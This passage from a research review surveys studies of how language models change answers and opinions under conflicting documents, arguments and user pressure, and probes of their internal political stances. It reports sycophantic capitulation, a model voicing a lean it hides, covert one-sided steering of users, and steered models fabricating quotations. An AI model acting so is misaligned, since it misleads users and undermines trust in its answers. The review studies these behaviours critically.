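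*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite of what Marjanović and colleagues found. In five of six models, changing facts were easier to update than permanent facts with a single answer. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, which was in both studies, accepted a new answer in *MuLan* on 53% of changing facts and 40% of single-answer permanent ones. Since the same model gave opposite results on the same broad distinction, the type of fact cannot be the whole explanation.

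Several differences in design could account for this:

| | Marjanović and colleagues | Fierro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a fact changeable | Revisions to that particular fact | The kind of fact, such as which team a player belongs to |
| What the model had learned | Usually could not answer unaided | Had answered correctly with high confidence |
| How the new answer appeared | A passage from Wikipedia | A sentence that began "Imagine that" |

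The phrase "Imagine that" is close to an instruction to use the new answer, and Jeripity Venkata's results show how much an instruction can matter. A model might also accept more readily that a footballer has changed clubs than that someone was born in a different place. That difference would matter most when the model has a firm answer and the prompt offers a clear alternative, as in the experiment by Fierro and colleagues.

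Popularity might have been a weak predictor in Marjanović and colleagues' study because of how they questioned the models, regardless of the kind of fact they used. They gave each model a document without first getting it to state an answer. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity had little effect in that situation even for stable facts, at least in four of the five models. To tell whether the method or the kind of fact explains the earlier result, researchers would need to test the same models on stable, changing and disputed facts, both with and without a stated answer.

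Newer work supports the idea that models have particular trouble with facts that change. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that weighs a model's knowledge against an outside database, and reports that the system sometimes uses the model's outdated knowledge instead of the current record. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on questions where published sources disagree. The models recalled the disagreement completely on 39% of questions where the sources had measured something differently, but on only 18% where the facts had changed over time.

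Attention heads are components of the network. Some appear to favour stored knowledge and others the document, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that they can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

### From facts to opinions

A model that accepts Néma as the capital of France has made a mistake. Opinion questions, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable, have no right answer to check against, so a high rate of switching after reading good essays could mean that the model is gullible or that it responds to good reasons.

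A sentence that names a film's director answers the question of who directed it, whereas an essay in favour of legal euthanasia gives reasons, and a model can accept every factual claim in it and still oppose legalisation. This may be why models' stances on political issues look harder to change than their answers to factual questions. When a single false sentence appeared alone, the models in Jeripity Venkata's study gave the answer it contained between 84.7% and 99.1% of the time. In the study of nine models and 24 political issues, a one-line argument against a model's stance changed that stance 16% of the time. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because the models differed and many of the facts were obscure.

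The effect of instructions probably carries over to questions of opinion. "Based on this essay, is euthanasia acceptable?" could be a request for the essay's conclusion or for the model's own verdict. If the prompt doesn't specify which, a researcher could mistake an accurate report of the essay for a change in the model's view.

None of these experiments covers moral or political opinions directly. The disputed questions in *DYNAMICQA* have short answers and come from cases where editors fought over a word or two. Human annotators who checked these questions agreed only moderately. Du and colleagues come somewhat closer with a test of whether two people or characters are friends or enemies. This requires a judgement about a relationship, but the training text usually makes the answer clear. Pythia was less susceptible to documents about well-known enemies than to documents about well-known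 friends.

An essay may also imply a position without stating it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) finds that models detect a conflict between documents more easily when one plainly calls something beneficial and another calls it harmful. They struggle when they have to infer each side's view from several texts. A model whose view doesn't change after it reads two subtle essays may not have detected the conflict between them.

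In the surveys of opinions, rewording often changed a model's stance on contested topics, yet answers about disputed facts were harder to shift with a document. The two findings are easier to reconcile because, on disputed facts, a large share of Llama 2's answers matched neither its earlier answer nor the document. This pattern is closer to instability than to conviction.

Popularity is also a poorer guide to opinions than to facts. Most texts that mention a film's director name the same person, so more exposure to the film usually means more exposure to one answer, while more exposure to euthanasia means more arguments on both sides. For stable facts, the effects of exposure and of agreement in the data are hard to separate. Researchers could separate them by comparing settled and divisive moral questions that appear equally often in the training data, provided they also knew how post-training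 had treated each question.

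## Experiments with counter-arguments and user pressure

A user who argues with a model gives it a reason to change its answer, whereas a false document supplies an answer to copy. The user usually also shows which answer they want. If the model changes sides, the argument may have been good, the model may already have been unsure, or post-training may have taught it to agree with people. The changed answer looks the same in each case, so experiments are most useful when they vary the argument, the model's certainty and the user's wishes separately.

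### Economic opinions under argument

Kabir and colleagues tested 12 models on 19 statements about economics from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. They asked each model for its opinion on the plain statement, the statement with a supporting argument, and its negation with an argument against the original. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. A classifier labeled each open-ended reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

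A stance counted as stable if the model stayed on the same side when it read the arguments. Stances fell into four classes, based on which side the model first took and whether the stance was stable.

| Class | First answer | Under argument | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-left | Left | Stays | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable-left | Left | Changes | 34.9% | 21.1% |
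| Stable-right | Right | Stays | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable-right | Right | Changes | 17.1% | 21.1% |

About half of the left-leaning models' stances changed under argument. Across all 228 combinations of model and statement, about 62% of the stances that went against a model's overall lean changed, compared with 43% of those that followed it. Perhaps a stance is more stable when the model's other views support it. But some of the stances against the lean may have been misread or chance answers, which would also look unstable.

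Stability varied a lot between topics within a single model. Qwen2.5-3B faced three different sets of arguments on each statement. It held its position against all three on about a quarter of the statements, including "The freer the market, the freer the people", but on many others it held against one set at most. It also held its position against all three on the claim that whatever benefits the most successful corporations is always good for everyone. The word "always" makes that claim easy to reject, so some of the stability may come from the wording.

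A tendency to agree could also produce many of the unstable stances. A model that agrees with every statement it reads would accept that the rich pay too much tax, and then accept the negated version too. Kabir and colleagues would record this as an unstable stance, although the argument had no effect.

### Personas and retraining

The same researchers checked whether unstable stances also change under other kinds of influence. They first told the models to answer as a person with strong left-leaning or right-leaning beliefs. On 95% of topics, Llama 2 13B never took firm stances on opposite sides across these conditions. This test is lenient, because a model that is firmly left-wing without a persona can give right-wing answers with one and still pass, as long as it abandons those answers under argument. Personas therefore rarely produced a firm opposite stance, but they may often have changed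 the immediate answer.

In a harder test, the researchers retrained three Llama models on 2,000 right-wing preference examples. Firm stances reversed completely on one of the 19 topics in Llama 2 13B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and six in Llama 2 7B. Stances that were unstable before retraining became firmly right-wing at similar rates whether they started on the right (61%) or the left (58%).

These models are small and old by current standards (the largest is Llama 2 70B), so the link between resistance to argument and resistance to retraining may not hold in newer models. It also may not hold outside economics.

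### Arguments on both sides of 107 issues

*MillStone* covers a wider range of topics. It takes 107 issues from ProCon, an Encyclopedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against, and puts each into six neutrally worded prompts. Each prompt forces a choice between two positions, and each position is listed first in half of the prompts. The researchers asked every question 15 times in each wording, first with no arguments and then with sets of arguments that were one-sided, split three to one, or balanced. The user never states an opinion, so sycophancy is a less likely explanation for any change in the answers.

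Five models answered all 107 questions. On 21 of them, all five took the same side almost every time. They backed school vaccine mandates and birth control, opposed book bans, and agreed that golf is a sport.

The models in *MillStone* also supported medical aid in dying 98.9% of the time on average. Moore and colleagues had found euthanasia to be one of the least consistent topics, but they asked several different questions about it. *MillStone* tested newer models and used a single proposition, which is narrower because medical aid in dying usually means that patients take the drug themselves. Still, the result supports the suspicion that much of the apparent inconsistency on euthanasia came from combining separate questions.

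Carefully balanced wording can still leave errors. The models supported medical marijuana and space colonisation 83.3% of the time, which is exactly five in six. Each issue had six prompts, so probably either one prompt reversed every model's answer or the researchers coded that prompt the wrong way round.

Refusals also make some disagreements between models look larger than they are. Claude 3.5 Haiku supported gun control in 98.9% of its answers and Claude Opus 4 in only 14.4%. But Opus 4 refused to choose 83.3% of the time, so it supported gun control in most of the answers where it picked a side. It stopped refusing when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Its training to abstain seems to apply when a prompt only asks for an opinion, and much less when the prompt looks like a request to weigh evidence.

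### How far the arguments moved the models

Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It moved to 100% in favour after reading only arguments for removal, and to 97.2% against after reading only arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut the negative verdicts to 6.7%. A few changes were in the opposite direction to the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 percentage points more likely to support a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one.

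The researchers combine these changes into an "open-mindedness" score for each issue:

score = (100/9) × Σ w × |p − p₀|

Here p₀ is the share of answers in favour without arguments, and p is the share with arguments. The weight w is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for lopsided ones and 1 for one-sided ones. A change counts only if it flips the majority answer.

On the ten issues where the first five models disagreed most, nine models scored between 5.7 (Grok 3 mini) and 10.6 (Grok 3). The scale runs from 0 to 100, but these scores are hard to compare with the theoretical maximum. A model that starts out always supporting a policy, switches completely whenever most of the arguments oppose it, and otherwise keeps its view would score only (1 + 2)/9, or 33. If it started at 51% in favour instead, it would score 17, even though the arguments would still decide its answer.

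For the same reason, a low score on a topic can mean either a firm stance or a weak one with little room to shift. Scores were highest on education and on law and order. Ceron and colleagues also found unusually weak stances on law and order, though they used different questions.

### Repetition can work as well as an argument

If good arguments change a model's answer, bare assertion should work much less well. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* with multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge and on safety, such as which response to a harmful request is safe. They argued for a wrong answer over three turns when the model had answered correctly, and for the right one when it had answered wrongly. Some messages appealed to evidence, experts or emotions, and others just repeated the claimed answer.

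The table shows how often each model had changed its answer after three turns, averaged over all the kinds of appeal.

| Model | Knowledge: gave up right answer | Knowledge: accepted correction | Safety: gave up right answer | Safety: accepted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 24.4% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 26.6% | 61.1% |
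| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Average of nine models | 79.3% | 93.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

GPT-4o kept about half of its right answers to knowledge questions after misleading persuasion. The study's headline figure, an accuracy of 27% after persuasion, understates the model's resistance because it includes questions the model got wrong before anyone argued with it.

Most models held their answers to safety questions more firmly than their answers to academic questions. Safety training could explain this, but so could greater certainty about the safety answers, since GPT-4o initially answered 85% of the safety questions correctly and only 56% of the academic ones.

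Repeating a wrong answer had most of the effect of citing evidence for it. Repetition made the two GPT models give up 32% of their right answers, compared with 41% for appeals to evidence. In the seven smaller open models, repetition was slightly more effective than evidence (76% against 74%). The evidence supported wrong answers, so it may not have been very convincing, but the smaller models gave way about as often when they got no reasons.

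Tan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards only for resisting persuasion. On safety questions, it gave up less than 1% of its right answers but accepted just 1.2% of corrections. Rewarding both resistance to false claims and acceptance of true ones gave a better balance, with the model giving up 14% of its right answers and accepting 70% of corrections. On academic questions, resistance training cut the share of right answers that the model gave up from 97% to 7%. Its accuracy before persuasion stayed at about 37%, so the training evidently changed how it responds to pressure without much changing its ability to answer the questions.

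### Subjects on which models give way

If models gave in to pressure only out of a general habit of agreeing, each model should give in about equally on every subject. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* compares yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and whether a piece of text is hate speech. The table shows the share of questions on which a model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one during up to four rounds of misleading persuasion.

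| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Medicine was the weakest subject for five of the six models, which fits an explanation based on uncertainty. The researchers tried to remove uncertain questions by keeping only those on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, but the smaller models may still have been unsure of many of them.

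The models differed widely in how firmly they held their views on hate speech. GPT-4o-mini was firmer on it than on any other subject, while Llama 3.3 70B was weakest on it. Even the two Qwen models differed by more than 40 points. The subject alone can't explain these differences, and post-training is a plausible cause.

The models' own confidence ratings fell over the rounds before they changed their answers. But asking for a rating lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. A plain instruction to keep correct answers worked much better. On a set of questions chosen because models had previously given way, it raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60% to 95% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 13% to 39%.

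### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A model can also adjust to a user who hasn't argued or even stated an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy disputes. Some prompts described the user's political group, some included a first-person opinion, and some had both or neither. Three judge models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

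The models that responded most to a user's identity tended to respond least to a stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. For Kimi K2.5, right-wing and left-wing identities produced comments 15.8 points apart, while stated opinions moved its comments 5.2 points away from the user's view. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Testing only stated opinions would make Kimi look independent of its users.

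Fu and colleagues also measured one-sidedness by recording how often a comment treated one position, whichever it was, as the only defensible one.

| Policy area | Llama 3.3 70B: neither | Llama: identity | Llama: opinion | Gemma 4 31B: neither | Gemma: identity | Gemma: opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | 27% | 18% | 69% | 39% | 65% | 42% |
| Economy | 13% | 11% | 54% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
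| Energy | 22% | 19% | 58% | 29% | 66% | 34% |
| Technology | 8% | 7% | 58% | 24% | 58% | 41% |
| Welfare | 30% | 28% | 73% | 32% | 69% | 37% |

When given no information about the user, both models were most even-handed on the economy or technology and more one-sided on diplomacy and welfare. The user's opinion affected Llama more than the user's identity did in all five areas, while the reverse was true of Gemma. Which kind of pressure works seems to depend far more on the model than on the topic. However, these areas are broad, and "welfare" alone includes health care, immigration and criminal justice.

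The evidence on conflicts between identity and opinion is less reliable. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, which suggests that they gave the group label more weight than the stated opinion. But GPT-4.1 wrote these opinions in the voice of each group, and at least one doesn't have the intended leaning. It was meant to be a right-leaning opinion from a left-wing user, but it ends by calling for a right to paid family leave. If other texts have the same fault, some of the test cases didn't contain the conflict they were meant to test.

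The identity prompts also told the model that it was preparing an analysis for this user. A model could take that as a request to tailor its comment to the user. Tailoring the comment is still a change of stance, but it differs from giving way to someone who disagrees.

### Giving way when certain and when unsure

To separate uncertainty from a habit of agreeing, researchers need to know how sure a model was before anyone challenged it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. They sampled most models 100 times on each question and calculated the entropy of the answers:

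H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples that chose option i. If all 100 answers are the same, H is 0. A 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits and an even split between two options gives 1 bit.

The researchers then asked a shorter version of the question, suggested a new wrong answer and told the model to choose between that and its own. The table shows how often the models switched, averaged over all seven.

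| Subject | Samples all agreed | Samples varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty made a large difference to how often some models switched. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of economics questions when its samples had agreed and on 77% when they had varied. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern on moral dilemmas. But in Olmo 3.1 32B, uncertainty made almost no difference on business questions (4.9% and 4.6%).

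Uncertainty still explains only a small part of the overall switching, because most answers were consistent to begin with. Leaving out every question with varied samples lowers the average switching rate by 2 or 3 percentage points in each subject. It also doesn't remove the differences between subjects. When their samples all agreed, the models still switched almost three times as often on diagnosis as on economics.

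Guo and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that switching at zero entropy is "pure sycophancy" caused by post-training. An option with a 1% chance would fail to appear in 100 samples more than a third of the time, so some zero-entropy answers may not have been fully certain. The follow-up prompt also includes a request to re-evaluate the question, which gives the model a reason to reconsider. And the study includes no base models, so it can't show that post-training created the tendency.

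Models also switched more often when the suggestion was a wrong answer they had found relatively plausible, or when it supposedly came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Deferring to an expert can be sensible for a model that is unsure. The claimed authority affected GPT-5.4 mainly when it was uncertain. Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B switched more often in response to it even when their answers had been completely consistent, which looks more like a habit of deference.

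### Does semantic entropy predict which answers will change?

Kabir and colleagues also link instability to uncertainty, which they measure by semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across repeated answers). They report that semantic entropy distinguishes unstable topics from stable ones with an AUROC of up to 0.78. At that value, a randomly chosen unstable topic has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen stable one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

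The 0.78 is for Llama 2 70B, which scored highest of the ten models tested this way. The other nine range from 0.54 to 0.72, and the average is about 0.65. With only 19 topics per model, the 95% interval around 0.65 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so a typical model's result could be chance. But all ten models scored above 0.5, which would be unlikely if there were no link.

Marjanović and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between semantic entropy and the effect of a document on changing facts (a correlation of 0.003). For comparison, an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 if the two groups are equally large and the scores follow a bell curve. The studies disagree only about whether the link is weak or absent.

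The results may differ partly because some concern opinions and others concern facts. When a model is asked for an opinion, high semantic entropy often means that it already argues for both sides, which is close to having an unstable stance. When it is asked for a fact, high entropy may only mean that it is guessing among many wrong answers. The models that Marjanović and colleagues tested could rarely answer unaided, so uncertainty may have been too common to distinguish one question from another. The difference between opinions and facts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted switching on exam questions with right answers.

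A model's initial confidence may also matter less when it is given a document. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models that read a single false sentence usually repeated its answer, however well known the subject was. If a model copies its answer from the document, it hardly matters how sure it was beforehand. A counter-argument on an economic question requires the model to form a judgement, so a weak initial preference could matter more.

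Kabir and colleagues record whether the answer changes sides, while Marjanović and colleagues measure how far the probabilities move. Suppose one model's support for a policy falls from 55% to 45%, and another's falls from 95% to 60%. The usual answer changes only in the first case, although the shift is much larger in the second. Uncertain answers start near 50%, so even a small shift can flip them. Semantic entropy could therefore help predict which answers will change sides, even if it barely predicts how far an argument or document moves them.

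## Where stances are represented inside the network

Semantic entropy and switching rates describe what a model writes. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record what the network computes before it writes anything. They can check whether a model that stays neutral on a question still leans one way internally, and whether firm stances are represented differently from unstable ones.

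### Reading and changing activations

A network processes text in layers. Llama 3.1 8B, used in several studies below, has 32 layers and represents each fragment of text as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Each layer adds to their values through two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier fragments. Feed-forward blocks work on one fragment at a time and seem to hold much of what the model has memorised. After the last layer, the network turns the list into a probability for each possible next fragment.

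A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Researchers fit the weights w to labelled examples, so that a high score for the activations h might mean "conservative" and a low one "liberal". The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the score. Steering does this while the model is writing by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the size of the change and a negative α lowers the score.

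A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect whether a question about gun control uses British or American spelling, even if the spelling has no effect on the answer. Steering tests whether changing the activations affects the answer, but a strong push can move them far outside their normal range, where changes in the text reveal little about how the model usually works. Researchers can also delete a direction by removing the part of h that lies along it. If the model depends on that direction alone, its answers should change.

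### A left–right direction

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Evans and Schein looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. For every attention head, they fitted a linear probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). On politicians left out of the fitting, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores, compared with about 0.15 when the scores were randomly shuffled. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well.

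The probes detected something more general than the politicians' scores, which are public and which the models might have memorised. To test for memorisation, the researchers applied the same probes to 400 news outlets without refitting them. The predictions correlated with the outlets' rated slant at 0.72 to 0.80.

Kim and colleagues then steered the models as they wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. The correlation between the strength of the steering and the slant of the essay was 0.61 in Llama 2 and about 0.4 in the other two models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. The researchers suggest that immigration and abortion attract a wider range of stances.

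This is a rare comparison of topics from inside a network, but it uses only 126 essays per issue, 42 from each model. A model can also respond weakly to steering without holding a firm stance. Training text probably contains few attacks on trust in science, which would give the model few examples of an opposing view to shift towards. Left and right both claim to defend free speech, so pushing the model along a left–right direction has no obvious effect on that topic.

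In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other languages. They first gave seven models the 62 statements of the Political Compass test in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instruction. Larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left, most strongly in English.

For the steering experiment, they used only Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a probe to each of its 1,024 attention heads, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. The best head, in layer 30, classified texts with 0.90 accuracy. To steer the model, they took the difference between the average activations for the two groups of texts and added it in the 256 most accurate heads. The model's position on the test shifted in the intended direction under all 11 wordings. The directions computed from English texts also worked in Turkish,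 Romanian, Slovenian and French, much as English preference training carried over to other languages in Weeber and colleagues' experiment.

However, steering also made some replies unusable. In Turkish, steering towards the liberal side raised the average number of invalid answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. This left fewer than half the statements to score, which makes the shift hard to interpret. The main results also don't break the effect down by topic.

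In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fitted probes to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. In the first few layers of the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes could barely distinguish Republican tweets from Democratic ones. By layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time.

The network carried more information about party than appeared in its answers. When asked directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam points out that the question is hard because many tweets have no partisan content. But the averages and spreads in Tam's data imply that a simple cut-off on the probe's scores would classify more than 80% of the same tweets correctly.

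Steering along this direction reversed the conclusions of some of the model's texts. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and when steered right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers. It also invented quotations from real politicians who suited the chosen side. But it argued against repealing Obamacare when steered either way, and its answers to questions about cars and home energy barely changed.

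Deleting the direction removed the partisan slant on some prompts but not others. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a neutral biography, while the one about Medicare for All still opposed the policy. One explanation Tam suggests is that some topics lie closer to the partisan direction than others. If so, a single left–right direction would capture a model's stance on some topics and miss it on others.

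### One direction or several?

The three studies above could not have found a separate direction for each topic, because they gave the probe a single political label for each text or speaker. American politicians who support gun control usually support abortion rights too. A probe trained on their names or tweets will learn these positions together, whether or not the network also represents the issues separately.

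The fitted probe separated the parties much better than the difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations did (0.945 against 0.715, where 0.5 is chance). Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension. But the probe could do better even if partisanship had only one, because it can also discount directions in which tweets differ for unrelated reasons, such as length or tone.

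Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for separate directions on purpose. They divided politics into four areas, each with a left and a right pole:

| Area | Left | Right | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
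| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Abortion, guns, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

Researchers used GPT-4o to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines. They then fitted directions for each area in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes distinguished the left-leaning statements from the right-leaning ones with an average accuracy of 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the model.

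In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, some of these directions overlapped unexpectedly. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. The network seems to separate the areas as it processes the text. However, both figures come from a method that classified statements less accurately than linear probes, so the early overlap could partly be noise.

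The separate probes also stayed accurate on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias website. A single left–right probe performed well on statements like those in its training set, but was less accurate on these new ones. Some of the probes' success may come from vocabulary, because GPT-4o wrote the training statements from keywords such as "equality" and "market". The areas are also much broader than a single topic. Abortion and guns share the civil direction, so the study can't show whether a model represents its stance on abortion separately.

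All these probes detect the slant of a text or a speaker. A model can recognise a conservative argument without favouring it, so these results don't show the model's own stance.

### Holding a position without voicing it

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tried to detect which side a model itself takes on contested questions. They wrote or adapted 220 questions, each with two opposing answers: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far people should trust AI. They put these to three commercial models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three with public weights (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B).

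They first asked each model six times which side it would take if it had to choose. The side it favoured counted as its own position. In fresh conversations, they then asked about the same question in three ways:

- **Advocacy.** The user asks for the strongest argument for one side.
- **Hypothetical.** The user has been asked the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
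- **Advice.** The user faces the decision personally and leans towards one side.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the sign so that positive scores favoured the model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the prompt favours the model's side and s₂ the score when it favours the opposite side. Then

own influence = (s₁ + s₂)/2

user's influence = (s₁ − s₂)/2

A model that fully backs whichever side the user prefers scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that always argues for its own side scores 4 and 4, so its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0. If a model never takes a side, both influences are 0.

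When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength and showed almost nothing of their own position. The average user's influence was 3.87. The models behaved very differently when the user wanted help with a question. The table gives the results for the hypothetical public policy prompts. The "forced choice" column shows how strongly the model backed its own side when it had to choose.

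| Model | Own influence | User's influence | Forced choice | Reached no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Sonnet and Muse both abstain on policy questions when they can, as some developers ask in their rules, so they look almost identical until they are forced to choose. Muse then took a strong position on 73% of the questions, and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse therefore has a strong lean that it doesn't normally voice, while Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Sonnet largely lacks strong views on policy. Sonnet does have some lean, however, because its average forced-choice score was 1.96, which the scoring guide describes as moderate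 support.

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra also took clear positions when forced to choose, but their free-text replies mostly followed the user's view. A survey of free-text replies could record these three models as unstable and Muse as neutral. All four have similarly strong leans but differ in how much they express them.

#### Moral questions and policy questions

Models pushed their own side hardest on moral dilemmas and least on public policy. Pradhan and colleagues say that every model pushed more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy. That can't be true of Grok on this scale, because four times its policy score of 1.52 is more than the maximum of 4. Still, the domains ranked in much the same order in all six models.

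Post-training is a natural explanation. Companies publish tests for political bias, but the researchers found no comparable test for advice on contested moral questions, so developers may have worked harder on political neutrality. The questions may also differ in how one-sided they are. One moral dilemma is whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information, and "no" is probably the majority answer both among people and in training text. The policy questions, such as whether to cancel student debt, have no such majority. The experiment can't separate these explanations without base models or a measure of how one-sided each question is.

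When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of the hypothetical replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user and model agreed. Of all the critical replies, 85% never stated a view as the model's own, which Pradhan and colleagues call covert steering of the user. The label fits some replies less well. Grok began all its replies on student debt with "No", which leaves little doubt about its verdict, even if Grok doesn't present it as an opinion.

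#### Reading and reversing the position

For the three models with public weights, the researchers fitted probes to predict whether a model's own side matched the side in the prompt. The result was clearest for Ministral, whose replies on policy questions followed the user almost completely. The probe still identified Ministral's own side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53, so the network represented a disagreement with the user that its replies did not show.

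A probe fitted to one kind of prompt also worked on the others, and the directions were similar. A probe trained on four domains also worked on the fifth, although the directions fitted to each domain differed. Two directions can differ and still overlap enough for one to predict the other's labels. Models therefore seem to represent agreement in a partly shared way across topics. But the direction only separates agreement with the prompt from disagreement, whatever the subject, so the network would have to represent a stance on student debt or euthanasia somewhere else.

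The researchers then steered the models against their own side during the hypothetical prompts. Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's barely changed. Steering by the same amount in a random direction had almost no effect, so the reversals depended on the direction used.

The full push was three times the normal gap between agreement and disagreement, enough to move a typical "disagree" activation well past the typical "agree" one. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at this strength, and the researchers excluded them. The better evidence comes from a push half as strong, which kept 96% of the replies readable and moved Ministral the same way.

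Deleting the direction changed nothing. The researchers suggest that the network stores the same information in more than one place and can therefore make up for the loss. The model doesn't need this direction to give its advice, even though steering along it can change that advice. Neither result establishes how the model normally gets from its position to its reply.

Pradhan and colleagues also steered the models during advocacy, and the replies stayed the same. They conclude that the network computes its own position in every setting but uses it only in some. This part of the experiment is weak because they steered only when the prompt asked for an argument against the model's own side, and they steered in the same direction as the request. The replies already backed the requested side at nearly full strength, so steering could hardly have strengthened them further. Steering towards the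 model's own side would have been a better test.

Muse has the largest gap between its forced choices and the views expressed in its replies, but its probe was the least accurate. When the researchers let the probes decide when to intervene, Muse's probe caught 51% of the disagreements and wrongly flagged 34% of the agreements. Ministral's probe caught 77% and wrongly flagged 26%. The claim that Muse has a strong position that its replies don't express therefore rests mostly on its forced choices rather than on internal evidence.

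### What post-training changes inside

If post-training teaches a model not to express a leaning, that leaning should still be visible inside the network. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model took sides, but not always the same political side, since it defended abortion rights and attacked Medicare for All. The post-trained model gave balanced descriptions every time.

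Tam scored both versions on the partisan direction from the earlier study. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.25, and the post-trained model's ran from −0.01 to 0.39. Because the direction came from the post-trained model, the base model's scores don't have a clear political meaning. The comparison therefore shows that the activations became more alike, but it doesn't measure how much partisanship, if any, disappeared.

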